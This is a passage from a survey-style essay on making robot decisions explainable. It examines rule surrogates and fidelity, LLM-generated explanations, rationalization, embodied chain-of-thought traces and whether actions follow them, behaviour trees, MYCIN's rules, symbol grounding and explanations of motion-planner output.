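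Kambhampati and colleagues describe their group's system, which uses this signal. When a person asks why a robot didn't follow another plan, the system tries the rejected actions many times in a simulator or learned model whose workings the person can't read. It then looks for a human concept that explains the failures, such as a missing precondition. For example, the arm can go round the cup only if there is a hand's width of free space. The system also reports its confidence in the explanation, based on the accuracy of its concept classifiers and the number of samples. If no combination of concepts explains the failures, it infers that its vocabulary may be incomplete.

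### Rules that imitate a network

A more ambitious translator replaces the whole network with a set of rules that behaves in the same way. Researchers call this a surrogate, and they measure its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\,\text{Rules}(x_i) = \text{Network}(x_i)\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the surrogate and the network agree on case $x_i$ and 0 when they don't. Even when fidelity is high, the cases in which they disagree may be the ones that matter. Suppose a network controls the bowl arm and its training data included cups but no human hands. An engineer tests the surrogate rule "stop if anything blocks the path" on 1,000 recorded moments.

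| Situation | Moments | Network | Surrogate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 900 | Continues | Continues |
| Cup in the path | 50 | Stops | Stops |
| Hand in the path | 50 | Continues | Stops |

The rule and the network agree in 950 of the 1,000 moments, so fidelity is 95%, but it is zero when a hand is in the path. An operator who read the rule would wrongly expect the arm to stop for a hand. If hands had appeared in only 5 of the moments and cups in 95, fidelity would have been 99.5% and the danger to anyone who reached in would have been the same. An engineer can guard against this by reporting fidelity separately for each kind of situation, but only for the kinds that someone thought to list.

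*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with 100 random sets of if-then rules, keeps those that agree best with a neural network, and combines and mutates them for 200 generations. A rule compares named inputs with thresholds or with each other, and a default rule covers cases where no other rule applies. When several rules apply, each adds a number to its answer's total, and the system chooses the answer with the highest total. The researchers tested this on three medical datasets, using small networks that gave yes-or-no answers.

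Rules that evolve only to agree with the network become too long to read. On heart disease data, one version averaged 132 conditions. Also rewarding shorter rules cut the average to 7 on that data, and from about 39 to 1.5 on breast cancer data, with little or no loss of accuracy on typical patients.

NeuroRule selects rules by fidelity, but Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy, the share of cases where the rules match the correct diagnosis. For breast cancer, they trained the network on the middle 80% of the data and held back patients with extreme values. On typical patients in the test, the network was always right and the longer rules were right 94.7% of the time, so the rules' fidelity was also 94.7%. On the patients with extreme values, the network was right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%. The two must have disagreed on at least 15% of these patients, so the rules' fidelity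 was at most 85%, lower than their accuracy.

Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' higher accuracy as a success, which it is for diagnosis. But the rules explained the network less well for unusual patients, where a doctor would have most reason to question it. Since the rules make better decisions than the network, someone who has them might do well to replace the network with them, which is close to what Stulp and colleagues recommend for robots.

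In another experiment, the researchers treated the original data as lost and extracted rules from the network's outputs for randomly generated patients. These rules were mostly less accurate on real patients. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network had learned poor distinctions in regions with little training data, and that the rules reproduced them. Reproducing those mistakes would make the rules more useful to a doctor who wanted to know how the network behaves.

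Applying this to a robot arm would take more work. Rules about medical records are readable from the start because the records contain named quantities such as age, but camera images don't. Kodavanti and colleagues leave image inputs and the uncertain actions of robots to future research. For now, an engineer who wanted rules for the bowl arm would first need a way to turn the images into predicates. If probes did this, their errors would carry over into the rules.

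## Translating robot decisions into natural language

An operator whose robot arm has stopped would usually rather be told why in a sentence than read a list of predicates. Language models have made such sentences easy to produce, but the same sentence can have very different origins, and the operator can't tell which by reading it. If the bowl robot answers "A cup is in my way", a language model may have reworded a fact that the robot had stored, a network may have produced what a person would probably say when an arm stops near a cup, or the robot's own model may have written the line before it computed the movement.

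### Rewording what the robot has recorded

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, such as plans and costs, and relations between them, such as "is cheaper than", so that a program can draw conclusions from stored facts. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026), in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, used one to help a robot compare its past work sessions. In a laboratory copy of a factory job, a robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 solid-state-drive cases for damage. When the robot was unsure about a case, it left that case to the person. The researchers recorded 18 runs, and their system explained how any two of them differed:

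1. It calculates each run's total time, number of inspections and cost, which here means the number of times the robot was unsure.
2. Logical rules compare the runs, label each one typical or atypical, and store the results as facts.
3. A retrieval program collects the facts about two runs and joins them with words such as "and" and "while".
4. A language model rewrites the result in plainer English.

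To decide what is typical, the system sorts the $n$ recorded values of a quantity and finds the shortest interval that contains at least 68% of them:

$$k = \lceil 0.68\,n \rceil, \qquad \text{interval} = [x_{(i)},\ x_{(i+k-1)}] \ \text{ with } i \text{ chosen to minimise } x_{(i+k-1)} - x_{(i)}$$

With 18 runs, $k$ is 13. A run is typical if its time, its number of inspections and its cost all fall within their intervals. Nobody has to specify in advance how long an inspection should take, but "typical" only means common, so if the robot were uncertain in most runs, its uncertainty would count as typical.

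The ontology and its rules determine which facts and comparisons the language model receives. The model may choose the wording and omit some of this information. In the researchers' example, its output begins, "Plan X is cheaper, faster, shorter, and better than Plan Y", and then correctly repeats the times, task counts and costs. It also gives the times in "time units", a phrase that is not in the retrieved text. This addition is harmless, but the system would not have stopped a harmful one. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the meaning, but no later step checks whether the model did so.

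Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared the texts before and after rewriting for all 153 pairs of runs. At the highest level of detail, the average length fell from 1,789 words to 132. To test whether the rewriting preserved the meaning, they counted the words in both versions and calculated how similar the counts were. The averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. But word counts ignore order, so "Plan X is faster than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is faster than Plan X" would get a perfect score, although they contradict each other. The results therefore show that the rewritten texts were shorter and kept much of the vocabulary, but not that they were true. One rewritten text was 941 words long and harder to read than its source, and the researchers advise anyone who adopts the method to inspect its output. They did not test it on users. An explanation took roughly 10 to 20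 seconds to generate, which is acceptable for a review after a shift but slow for an operator whose robot arm has stopped.

That operator first needs to know which part of the robot caused the halt. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) give each of a robot's modules its own explainer and add a selector that chooses which one answers. They tested this on TIAGo, a mobile robot doing household tasks. The speech explainer fills in a fixed template, while the navigation explainer gives a language model the relevant part of the log. When the robot fails to get help from a person, another explainer uses a causal model to find what would have led to success. The selector checks the latest plan and calls the explainer for any part that failed. If nothing failed, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

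Love and colleagues set up 20 situations, most of them faults, and varied the task instruction and the question to get 180 answers. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received all the logs, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and had a language model merge the answers.

| Design | Named the real cause | Included a false statement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
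| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, merged | 92% | 32% | 10.1 s |
| One language model with all logs | 73% | 28% | 7.9 s |

In one situation the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR gave only this reason. The merged version gave it too, but falsely added that the robot's plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. An operator who believed this would have unplugged the robot and then looked for a planning fault. Extra material made the language model less accurate even when its input contained the right answer, so choosing what the model reads matters as much as recording the facts.

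The test favoured HEXAR in some ways. Each situation had one prepared cause, and this version of the selector always picks a single explainer, so it might explain only one of two problems that occurred together. Three of the researchers judged the answers, although they did not know which system had produced each one. The selector chose correctly 179 times out of 180, but it was working with separate modules whose failures showed up in the plan. It would have no such modules to choose between in a VLA that perceives, plans and moves in one network.

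### Plausible reasons from people who did something similar

Another approach doesn't need a record of the robot's reasons. In *Rationalization* (2018), Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues proposed that an AI system should explain an action as a person would have explained it. They pointed out that people don't always have access to their own reasons and often make up a plausible account when asked, and that listeners accept this account as some insight into the speaker's mind.

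Their test case was Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which gave 225 pairs of actions and remarks. From these, the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate many similar remarks, and trained a neural network to translate game situations into them. Its input was

$$(s_1,\ a,\ s_2) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{sentence}$$

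where $s_1$ is the map and the frog's position before the move, $a$ is the move, and $s_2$ is the situation afterwards. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of cases. Always choosing the most common kind of remark would have scored about 17% to 20%.

Those figures measure agreement with what a player might say. The input contains nothing about how the game-playing program chose its move, so two programs that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation. Ehsan and colleagues write that a rationalization need not reflect the true decision process, and that it may need support from other methods when accuracy matters. The advantages of rationalization are speed and language that non-experts find natural.

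Fifty-three participants watched three robots perform identical actions. One robot gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalizing robot highest for satisfaction, and one wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

That reaction is a reason for operators to be cautious. Suppose engineers trained such a network on people who talked while steering the bowl arm by hand. People stop when a cup is in the way, so the network would learn to mention any nearby cup, even when the arm had stopped for another reason.

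### Reasoning that the robot writes before it moves

Some VLAs write text at each step before they output a movement. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version, ECoT, in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by retraining OpenVLA. Researchers call the text for one step a trace. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a trace from a simulated arm carrying a black bowl from the top of a cookie box to a plate. The table condenses this trace and adds made-up positions to show the full sequence that Zawalski and colleagues use.

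| Part of the trace | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Place the bowl on the plate |
| Plan | Lift the bowl and carry it to the plate; lower and release it |
| Subtask | Carry it to the plate, which is to the right; rise to clear the cookie box |
| Movement | Go diagonally to keep a safe height; command: "move right" |
| Gripper position | Pixel (118, 96) |
| Object positions | Bowl: a box from (104, 90) to (134, 112); plate: a box from (170, 120) to (220, 150) |
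| Action | Seven numbers for the arm and gripper |

The model generates the trace from top to bottom, and each part depends on the parts before it. If $o_t$ stands for the camera image and the instruction, and $r_1, \dots, r_N$ for the parts of the trace, then

$$r_i \sim P(r_i \mid o_t,\ r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}), \qquad A_t \sim P(A_t \mid o_t,\ r_1, \dots, r_N)$$

The model computes the action $A_t$ in the second formula. The trace is one of the inputs, so the text can affect the movement, which the Frogger explanations could not do. But $o_t$ is also an input, so the model can compute the action without relying on the text, just as a hierarchical VLA can act without relying on its plan. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write one plan and carry out another, although in their experience the text and the movement often agreed.

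Even within a single trace, the reasoning doesn't always match the command. In the bowl example, the reasoning calls for a diagonal movement that gains height, but the command is only to move right. Duan and colleagues include another trace in which a simulated arm approaches a bottle of salad dressing. The reasoning is that sustained motion avoids delays, but the command is "stop", so an operator who asked why the arm had stopped would read a reason for it to keep moving. Duan and colleagues warn that the models behind these traces are less reliable on simulated images. A trace from a physical arm is closer to what the operator in the bowl scene wants. In that trace, the reason for the command "stop" is that the arm is waiting for a clear path between a microscope and a drill.

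The reasons in the training data are a kind of rationalization. Zawalski and colleagues started from recorded demonstrations in which people steered a robot arm without explaining their actions. They used one model to describe each scene and another to locate the objects, and calculated the direction of movement from the arm's recorded motion. Google's Gemini then wrote a plan and a short reason for each step. It had no access to the demonstrators' thoughts, so a robot trained on its text learns to give reasons that sound right for the movement.

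Written reasoning still improved the robot's performance. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per method on a physical arm. With the camera in its usual place, OpenVLA trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 44% of the time without ECoT and 66% with it. From an unfamiliar camera angle, ECoT raised the success rate from 30% to 64%. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48% from both camera positions. Much of the benefit therefore came from the parts of the trace that link the words to the camera image.

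An operator can also use a trace to diagnose and correct the robot's mistakes. When one arm failed to pick up a screwdriver, its trace showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. In another experiment, a person could interrupt each run once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to match the remark, and the robot kept the new version for five steps. Zawalski and colleagues report that this raised the success rate by 48% on the hardest tasks, where the robot alone had succeeded only 32% of the time. Such remarks helped models that did not write out their reasoning less.

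### What readable reasoning can add

Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARC*, report much larger gains from a different kind of trace. They first trained π0.5 on ECoT-style text and examined attention, the weights that set how much the network draws on each part of its input. The part that produces movements relied on the images and gave the text little weight. The researchers suspect that the model learned to bypass the text because a plan or a list of objects can often be predicted from the image and instruction it already has, so the text adds no new information.

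Their traces instead connect the current state to the purpose of the next action. For the bowl scene, a trace might read: "The gripper is holding the bowl, but the plate is still to the right. Letting go now would drop the bowl on the table. Carry it over the plate so that it can be released safely, and keep clear of the cup. The task is not complete." Gemini and GPT-5.5 wrote such traces for 1.2 million moments from about 75,000 recorded demonstrations, so these reasons were also written after the fact.

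Training π0.5 on correct traces was not enough. When the researchers gave it conflicting traces for the same scene, its movements hardly changed. They therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated movement, and added a penalty:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cf}} = \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ m - d)^2\big]$$

Here $d$ is the average difference between the demonstrated movement and the one the model generates from the false trace, and $m$ is a required margin. If the model ignores the text, $d$ is small and the penalty applies. The penalty forces the model's movement to depend on the text, but any movement far enough from the demonstration avoids the penalty, so only the correct traces can teach the model to do what the text describes. An operator who edits a trace can expect the arm to change course, but can be less sure that it will take the intended course.

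On RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 28.0% to 45.3%. With vague instructions, it rose from 15.2% to 45.1%. The project page for *ARC* reports an increase from 9.5% to 91.7% on a real arm. The researchers ran each of 28 tasks three times, so these percentages correspond to 8 and 77 successes in 84 runs.

For the real-robot tests, the researchers chose tasks that require inference, such as putting the second tallest object in a bowl or finding what is hidden behind a carton. While the robot is running, a separate and much larger vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the traces from the camera images, because π0.5's language component is less reliable at writing traces than at using them. The original π0.5 ran without Qwen's help, so part of the real-robot gain may come from having a stronger model work out which object is second tallest. The 17-point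 gain on RoboLab-120 is a better guide to ordinary tasks, though Qwen helped there too.

In this arrangement, the text on the operator's screen is Qwen's interpretation of the scene, which π0.5 receives as advice. The text explains the arm's movement only as far as π0.5 follows it. It may also be out of date. In one example run, Qwen refreshed the trace about once a second while the arm received 15 commands a second. The system also keeps the old trace if Qwen returns an invalid one. If someone puts a cup in the arm's path and the arm stops, the screen may still describe carrying the bowl to the plate.

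### What it costs in time

OpenVLA generates seven tokens per step, while ECoT generates about 350. Much of this text is repetitive because, as the Stanford AI Lab points out, current models usually follow a fixed template that lists every visible object at every step. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) count the need for specialised training data as another drawback.

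Duan and colleagues reduce the delay by reusing text. In 1,110 recorded episodes, only 8.4% of the plan changed on average from one step to the next. Their method, Fast ECoT, therefore keeps the previous reasoning trace and generates all parts of the new one at the same time, basing each part on the old version of the parts before it. In an asynchronous version, the arm moves as soon as the action is ready, while the model continues generating the text in the background.

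| Version | Time per step, simulation | Success, simulation | Time per step, real arm | Success, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECoT | 5.0 s | 70.3% | 5.6 s | 64.0% |
| Fast ECoT | 2.2 s | 80.0% | 2.5 s | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 0.7 s | 77.5% | 0.7 s | 70.0% |

The extra speed did not reduce success overall. Storing the original model's numbers at lower precision is a simpler way to get part of that speed, and it cut the time to 2.2 seconds in simulation, with 75.3% success. At 0.7 seconds per step, the robot is still slow to react to a hand that enters its path, so the hard safety limits discussed earlier would remain necessary.

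The speedup has a less obvious drawback for the operator, who may see a trace that the action wasn't based on. ECoT computes each action from the trace it has just written, whereas Fast ECoT produces the new action and the new trace together and bases the action on the previous trace. Suppose the arm stops at step 40 and the screen shows the trace from step 40. The model based the stop on the trace from step 39 or, in the asynchronous version, on a mixture of older pieces. An investigator would get the wrong reason from a log that pairs each movement with the text generated alongside it, but engineers could avoid this by storing the text that the model read before each movement.

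Duan and colleagues checked whether the faster versions still depended on their reasoning. They made the model act after only the first $i$ parts of the trace and compared the result $A_i$ with the action $A$ that followed the complete trace:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The double bars mean that they added up the differences across all the action's numbers. If the model would have moved the arm 1 cm right after reading only the plan, but moved it 4 cm right and 2 cm up after the full trace, the score is 3 + 2 = 5. They call this action faithfulness, and a higher score means the later text had more influence. Fast ECoT scored about the same as ECoT for most parts of the trace, while the asynchronous version generally scored lower. The score was also notably low when the model wrote nothing, which means it chose nearly the same movement without any reasoning. Duan and colleagues think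 this is a leftover from OpenVLA, which learned to act without a trace.

Despite what its name suggests, this score measures only whether the text changes the movement, not whether the movement matches the text. For example, the score would be high if writing "stop" made the arm speed up.

### Reasoning without words

Some designers avoid the delay by having the model plan without words. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Thinking in Text and Images* that existing VLAs usually keep their planning in latent states (activations). Such a model can plan without generating hundreds of tokens, but its operator has no written trace to read. The operator therefore can't notice in the trace that the model has labelled a hammer as a screwdriver, or correct the error by rewriting a line. Engineers could train probes to recover some of the plan, but it would be uncertain whether the robot uses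 the information the probes read.

Liu and colleagues also argue that text-only traces can put the steps in the right order but miss spatial constraints. For example, "Carry the bowl to the plate" doesn't show whether the arm will clear the cup. Predicted images show more of the geometry but often cover only the next part of the task. Liu and colleagues' own traces alternate between text and images.

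*ACoT-VLA* (2026) replaces the words with draft movements. One component proposes a rough path, another extracts hints about the action from the network's internal representations, and the part that controls the arm uses both. Operators can't read the hints, which are activations like any others, but a program could draw the path over the camera image. An operator might then see that the arm was heading for the wrong bowl before it got there, and more quickly than by reading a paragraph. Zawalski and colleagues had tried something similar by training a version of ECoT to predict the gripper's next four positions.

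A drawn path shows the operator what the robot will do next but does little to explain why. In the bowl scene, if the path ended halfway to the plate, the operator would know in advance where the arm would stop. But the path would look the same whether the robot was stopping because it had detected the cup or because it had lost track of the plate.

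## Whether rules stay understandable in a working robot

The two-line program that stopped the bowl arm is easy to read, and much of the case for explicit reasoning relies on examples about that short. A robot that works a full shift also needs rules for slippery bowls, stacked plates, low batteries and people who reach across the table. It needs a camera to check whether those rules apply and a motion planner to carry out their actions.

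### From one rule to a thousand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton describes a strict test of readability called simulatability. A model passes if a person can take its inputs and work through every step to its output in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules, or a deep enough decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

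Length is only part of the trouble, because rules also affect each other. Suppose an engineer puts two new rules ahead of the bowl robot's stop rule, and the robot applies the first one whose conditions hold:

```
1. retreat     if  hand-near(arm)
2. slow-down   if  carrying(X), full(X), moving-fast
3. stop        if  carrying(X), target(Y), blocked(Y)
```

The second rule keeps soup from spilling. The third rule is unchanged, but an operator who reads it alone will now wrongly expect a fast-moving arm with a full bowl to stop at once for a cup. Any pair of rules might conflict in this way. Three rules form three pairs, and $n$ rules form $n(n-1)/2$, so a program with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs.

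Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much extra complexity hinders a reader. They wrote small rule sets for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge wouldn't help, and analysed answers from 367 people who had passed a set of practice questions. In some questions, participants worked out the system's recommendation, which directly tests simulatability. In others, they judged whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, or whether changing one input would alter the verdict.

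| Change | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line in the rule set | 1.0–1.2 s |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 1.6–2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 s |
| Defining those concepts separately, by name, instead of writing them out inside the rules | 8–13 s |
| Asking about a changed input instead of asking for a prediction | 9–21 s |

None of the changes to the rule sets significantly affected accuracy, but the longest sets had only about ten lines, and participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed. If each line still added a second with 1,000 rules, which nobody has tested, a person would need about 17 minutes to make a single prediction.

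The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rule, and found that people were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which readers did better with independent if-then rules than with if-then-else chains. In a chain, a reader has to check that none of the earlier rules applies before using the next one. The three rules above form such a chain, and so does any robot program that ranks its rules by priority.

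The most discouraging result comes from a task with simulated robots. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formal specification of how one team would move. The specifications were written in a temporal logic related to the notation Arnold and colleagues used for their shopping robot's ban on stealing. Participants had to judge whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

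Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Length didn't explain the errors, at least within the tested range of 17 to 49 symbols.

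The question in that experiment is harder than most that an operator asks, because answering it means ruling out every losing plan instead of predicting one move. But it is close to what the safety inspector at the nuclear waste store wanted to know, and engineers often write such specifications for inspectors. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than its authors. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of misconceptions about a similar logic, adds that a planner does not protect users who misunderstand their own rule, because it produces whatever behaviour the rule describes.

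### Behaviour trees

Lipton also noted that a decision tree can be huge while the path to any one answer stays short. Someone who wants to understand a single decision can follow that path and ignore the rest. Defenders of explicit reasoning can therefore reply that engineers should organise a large rule base as a hierarchy, and many robots already have such a hierarchy, called a behaviour tree.

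Here is a small tree for the bowl task:

```
SEQUENCE  put the bowl on the plate
 |- action     hold the bowl
 |- FALLBACK   bring the bowl over the plate
 |   |- SEQUENCE  go straight
 |   |   |- condition  path clear
 |   |   |- action     move straight to the plate
 |   |- SEQUENCE  go round
 |   |   |- condition  gap wide enough
 |   |   |- action     move round the obstacle
 |   |- action     wait for help
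 |- action     release the bowl
```

The program runs the tree from the top at regular intervals, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order, starting each one only if the previous one succeeds. A fallback node starts each one only if the previous one fails, so its later children are backups.

If a cup is in the way, "path clear" fails, so "go straight" fails. The fallback then tries "go round", which fails because the gap beside the cup is too narrow, and then "wait for help", which returns "running". The top sequence therefore never reaches the step that releases the bowl, and the arm stays in mid-air.

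*Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that answer questions from a behavior tree. They sort the tree's nodes into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions, and hide nodes that only manage retries or repeat a child's name. To answer "What are you doing?", the program gives the name of the running node. To answer "Why?", it finds the nearest named ancestor with a different name, so the bowl arm would reply, "I wait for help in order to bring the bowl over the plate." To answer "What went wrong?", it finds a fallback whose first child failed, then searches below it for the first failed check or action. The bowl arm would report that it could not bring the bowl over the plate because "path clear" failed.

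These answers can only be as clear as the names in the tree. In a taxi simulation, the program answered a why-question with "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The failure answer would also be incomplete for the bowl arm's operator, who would learn about the blocked path but not the narrow gap that ruled out the detour. Han and colleagues worked through examples from a robot that collects gearbox parts but left user tests for later.

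A more recent method deals with the detour. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn the tree into a causal model. It has variables for whether each node ran, what it decided and what it returned, along with variables for the state of the world. A question takes the form $\mathrm{why}(A, B)$, where $A$ is what happened and $B$ is what the person expected. The program takes a variable $X$ with the actual value $x$, sets it to some other value $x'$, and recomputes everything that depends on it:

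$$\text{if } \mathrm{do}(X = x') \text{ leads to } B, \text{ then } X = x \text{ is a reason for } A$$

If no single change leads to $B$, the program tries changing two variables at once, and so on. In the bowl scene, the program's answer to "Why did you wait instead of going straight?" is the blocked path, because clearing it would have let the arm go straight. Its answer to "Why did you wait instead of going round?" is the narrow gap.

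To test the method, Love and colleagues changed one fact in a robot's starting situation and asked the program why the behaviour then differed. They used random trees and a 33-node tree for a simulated robot that runs memory exercises. In all 883 cases where the behaviour changed, the explanations included the altered fact. This perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a correct search would almost certainly find the altered fact. The program tries every variable that could matter, and changing that fact back has to restore the original behaviour.

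The number of explanations is more of a concern. In the memory exercise, the program returned about ten per question on average, and as many as 37. All of them were valid, so someone would have to choose which to give. The method also assumes that the same situation always produces the same result, which isn't true of a gripper that sometimes slips.

Hierarchy can also slow readers, because every branch of a tree is a named intermediate concept. Of the changes Lage and colleagues made to their rules, adding separately named concepts slowed readers most. But people had to unpack every concept to answer the study's questions, while an operator who reads "go round: failed" can often stop there. I expect hierarchy to help more with explaining a halt than with predicting one, because prediction may require reading through branches that haven't run yet.

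### Rules without their reasons

Even a short rule can be hard to understand if nobody recorded why it is there. William Clancey found this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His 1983 paper, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can discolour the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this fact, so the rule didn't include it. Students who see only the rule don't learn the reason, which they would need to judge when an infection is dangerous enough to justify stained teeth.

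Other reasons were implicit in the order of the conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age check was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it looks like medical evidence, and MYCIN's WHY command would display both conditions in the same way. Clancey also reported that people who hadn't written the rules found them hard to modify, which weakens the earlier argument that explicit rules are easy to repair.

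The bowl arm has the same problem. Changing its threshold for a blocked path from 10 cm to 5 cm seemed a simple repair, but suppose the 10 cm came from this sum:

$$d_{\min} = \underbrace{4}_{\text{stopping distance}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{camera error}} + \underbrace{3}_{\text{safety margin}} = 10\ \text{cm}$$

A threshold of 5 cm no longer covers both the arm's stopping distance and the camera error. The edited rule is as readable as the old one, but an engineer can't tell from reading it that the threshold is too small.

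To remedy this, Clancey stored the missing knowledge separately. In NEOMYCIN, a redesign of MYCIN, he took the strategy for questioning a patient out of the medical rules and wrote separate rules for it. William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, generated an advisory program for the heart drug digitalis from stored medical facts and general principles, and recorded how it had derived each part. The program could then justify a step by citing the facts behind it.

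If the bowl robot computes its threshold from the three distances, fitting a camera with an error of 1 cm lowers the threshold to 8 cm and updates the explanation too. If an engineer only writes the sum in a comment, the explanation can go out of date while the rule keeps running. Derivations like this take more work to write and check, and they won't cover everything, since some thresholds in working robots are probably justified only by having done well in trials.

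### A sound rule applied to a false fact

Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compares a system that only manipulates symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. A program can apply rules about on(bowl, plate) without error even if nothing connects those symbols to a real bowl or plate. Harnad proposed that neural networks could supply the connection by learning to pick out categories from sensory input. Many robots now work in roughly that way, so when the network misidentifies an object, the rules are applied to the wrong facts.

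An error might run through the bowl robot as follows:

1. The arm holds the bowl just in front of the plate, and from the camera's angle the two overlap.
2. A network gives on(bowl, plate) a score of 0.94, and the program treats any score above 0.9 as true.
3. The rule "release X if X is on its target" fires.
4. The gripper opens and the bowl falls onto the table.

If the operator asks why the robot let go, it answers, "Because the bowl was on the plate." If asked how it knows, it answers that it observed this. The explanation is faithful, since that belief did cause the release, but the bowl was not on the plate. Han and colleagues describe a real case in which sensor noise made it hard for their gearbox robot to tell apart two parts of similar height, so it could pick up the wrong one without detecting the mistake. If then asked "What are you doing?", it would name the part it was supposed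 to be holding.

Longer rules make this worse. If a rule has six conditions and the camera independently gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all six right only 74% of the time ($0.95^6$).

Engineers can reduce the damage by storing the evidence with each predicate. The robot could then answer that "the bowl is on the plate" scored 0.94, and show the image it used. A second sensor can catch some errors. If the gripper still bears the bowl's full weight, the bowl can't be resting on the plate, and a rule can trigger a warning. Such rules only catch contradictions that someone anticipated.

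An operator who can see the table will know to suspect the camera rather than the rule, but a remote operator watching through the same camera may be fooled by the same overlap. Even accurate perception isn't enough if the planner has no suitable inputs for what is perceived, as with the self-driving planner and cyclists.

### Explaining the path

Now suppose the camera is right, the gap is wide enough, and the arm goes round the cup. It swings left, over a laptop, and the operator asks why it didn't go right. The plan contains only "move round the obstacle", so the answer has to come from the motion planner. In the classical form, the planner looks for a trajectory $\xi$ with the lowest cost that satisfies every constraint:

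$$\min_{\xi}\ C[\xi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_i[\xi] \le 0 \ \text{ for all } i$$

The cost $C$ might measure how much the joints move, and the constraints $H_i$ cover collisions, speed limits and reaching the target. Planners normally return only a trajectory or a failure message. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) describes two prototypes that also provide explanations.

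A user who asks why the arm took path A instead of path B first draws B. If B breaks a constraint, the program finds the closest path that doesn't and asks whether the user meant that one. It then compares how A and the user's path score on the planner's objective. If A scores better, that is why the planner chose it. If not, the planner missed the better path because its search started from a poor first guess. When the planner finds no path at all, the program solves the problem again with different sets of constraints removed and reports a small change that would have made it solvable.

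Brandão and colleagues showed 29 experienced roboticists four such explanations from a simulated household robot. A companion paper, *How experts explain motion planner output*, reports the roboticists' criticisms.

| Question | Generated explanation | What some experts wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Why not approach the handle from the front? | The frontal path costs more | Which movements make it costly |
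| Why couldn't you reach the tap? | The speed limit, target and obstacles conflict; it would work with no speed limit and the target moved 15 cm | Why they conflict |
| Why couldn't you get your arm under the table? | The search began from a bad first guess | A planner that tries other guesses by itself |
| Why not pass the table on the left? | The search had 10 seconds; 30 would have been enough | Why that path takes longer to find |

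The median rating for each explanation was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for the reasons for failure given by the experts' usual planners. These ratings measure the experts' satisfaction, so they don't show that an operator would understand the robot better. The experts also asked for deeper causes, much as Clancey's students needed them. One said that running time "is usually a symptom, not a cause". Seven of the 29 wanted explanations to include suggested changes, such as moving an object 2 cm closer.

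Experts gave chance as one reason for a planner's choice. Many planners build a path from random samples, so the arm may have gone left only because a good sample on the left came up first. In that case, chance is the best answer to an operator who asks why the arm went left, and any other reason a program gave would be made up.

All four examples concern paths, and none explains how hard the gripper should squeeze a bowl. The methods also need a written cost function and constraints. In the combined systems described earlier, a learned controller often handles the steps with the most contact, and it may have neither in readable form. An engineer who wants to explain the grip would then have to interpret the neural network.

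### What survives, and how to test the rest

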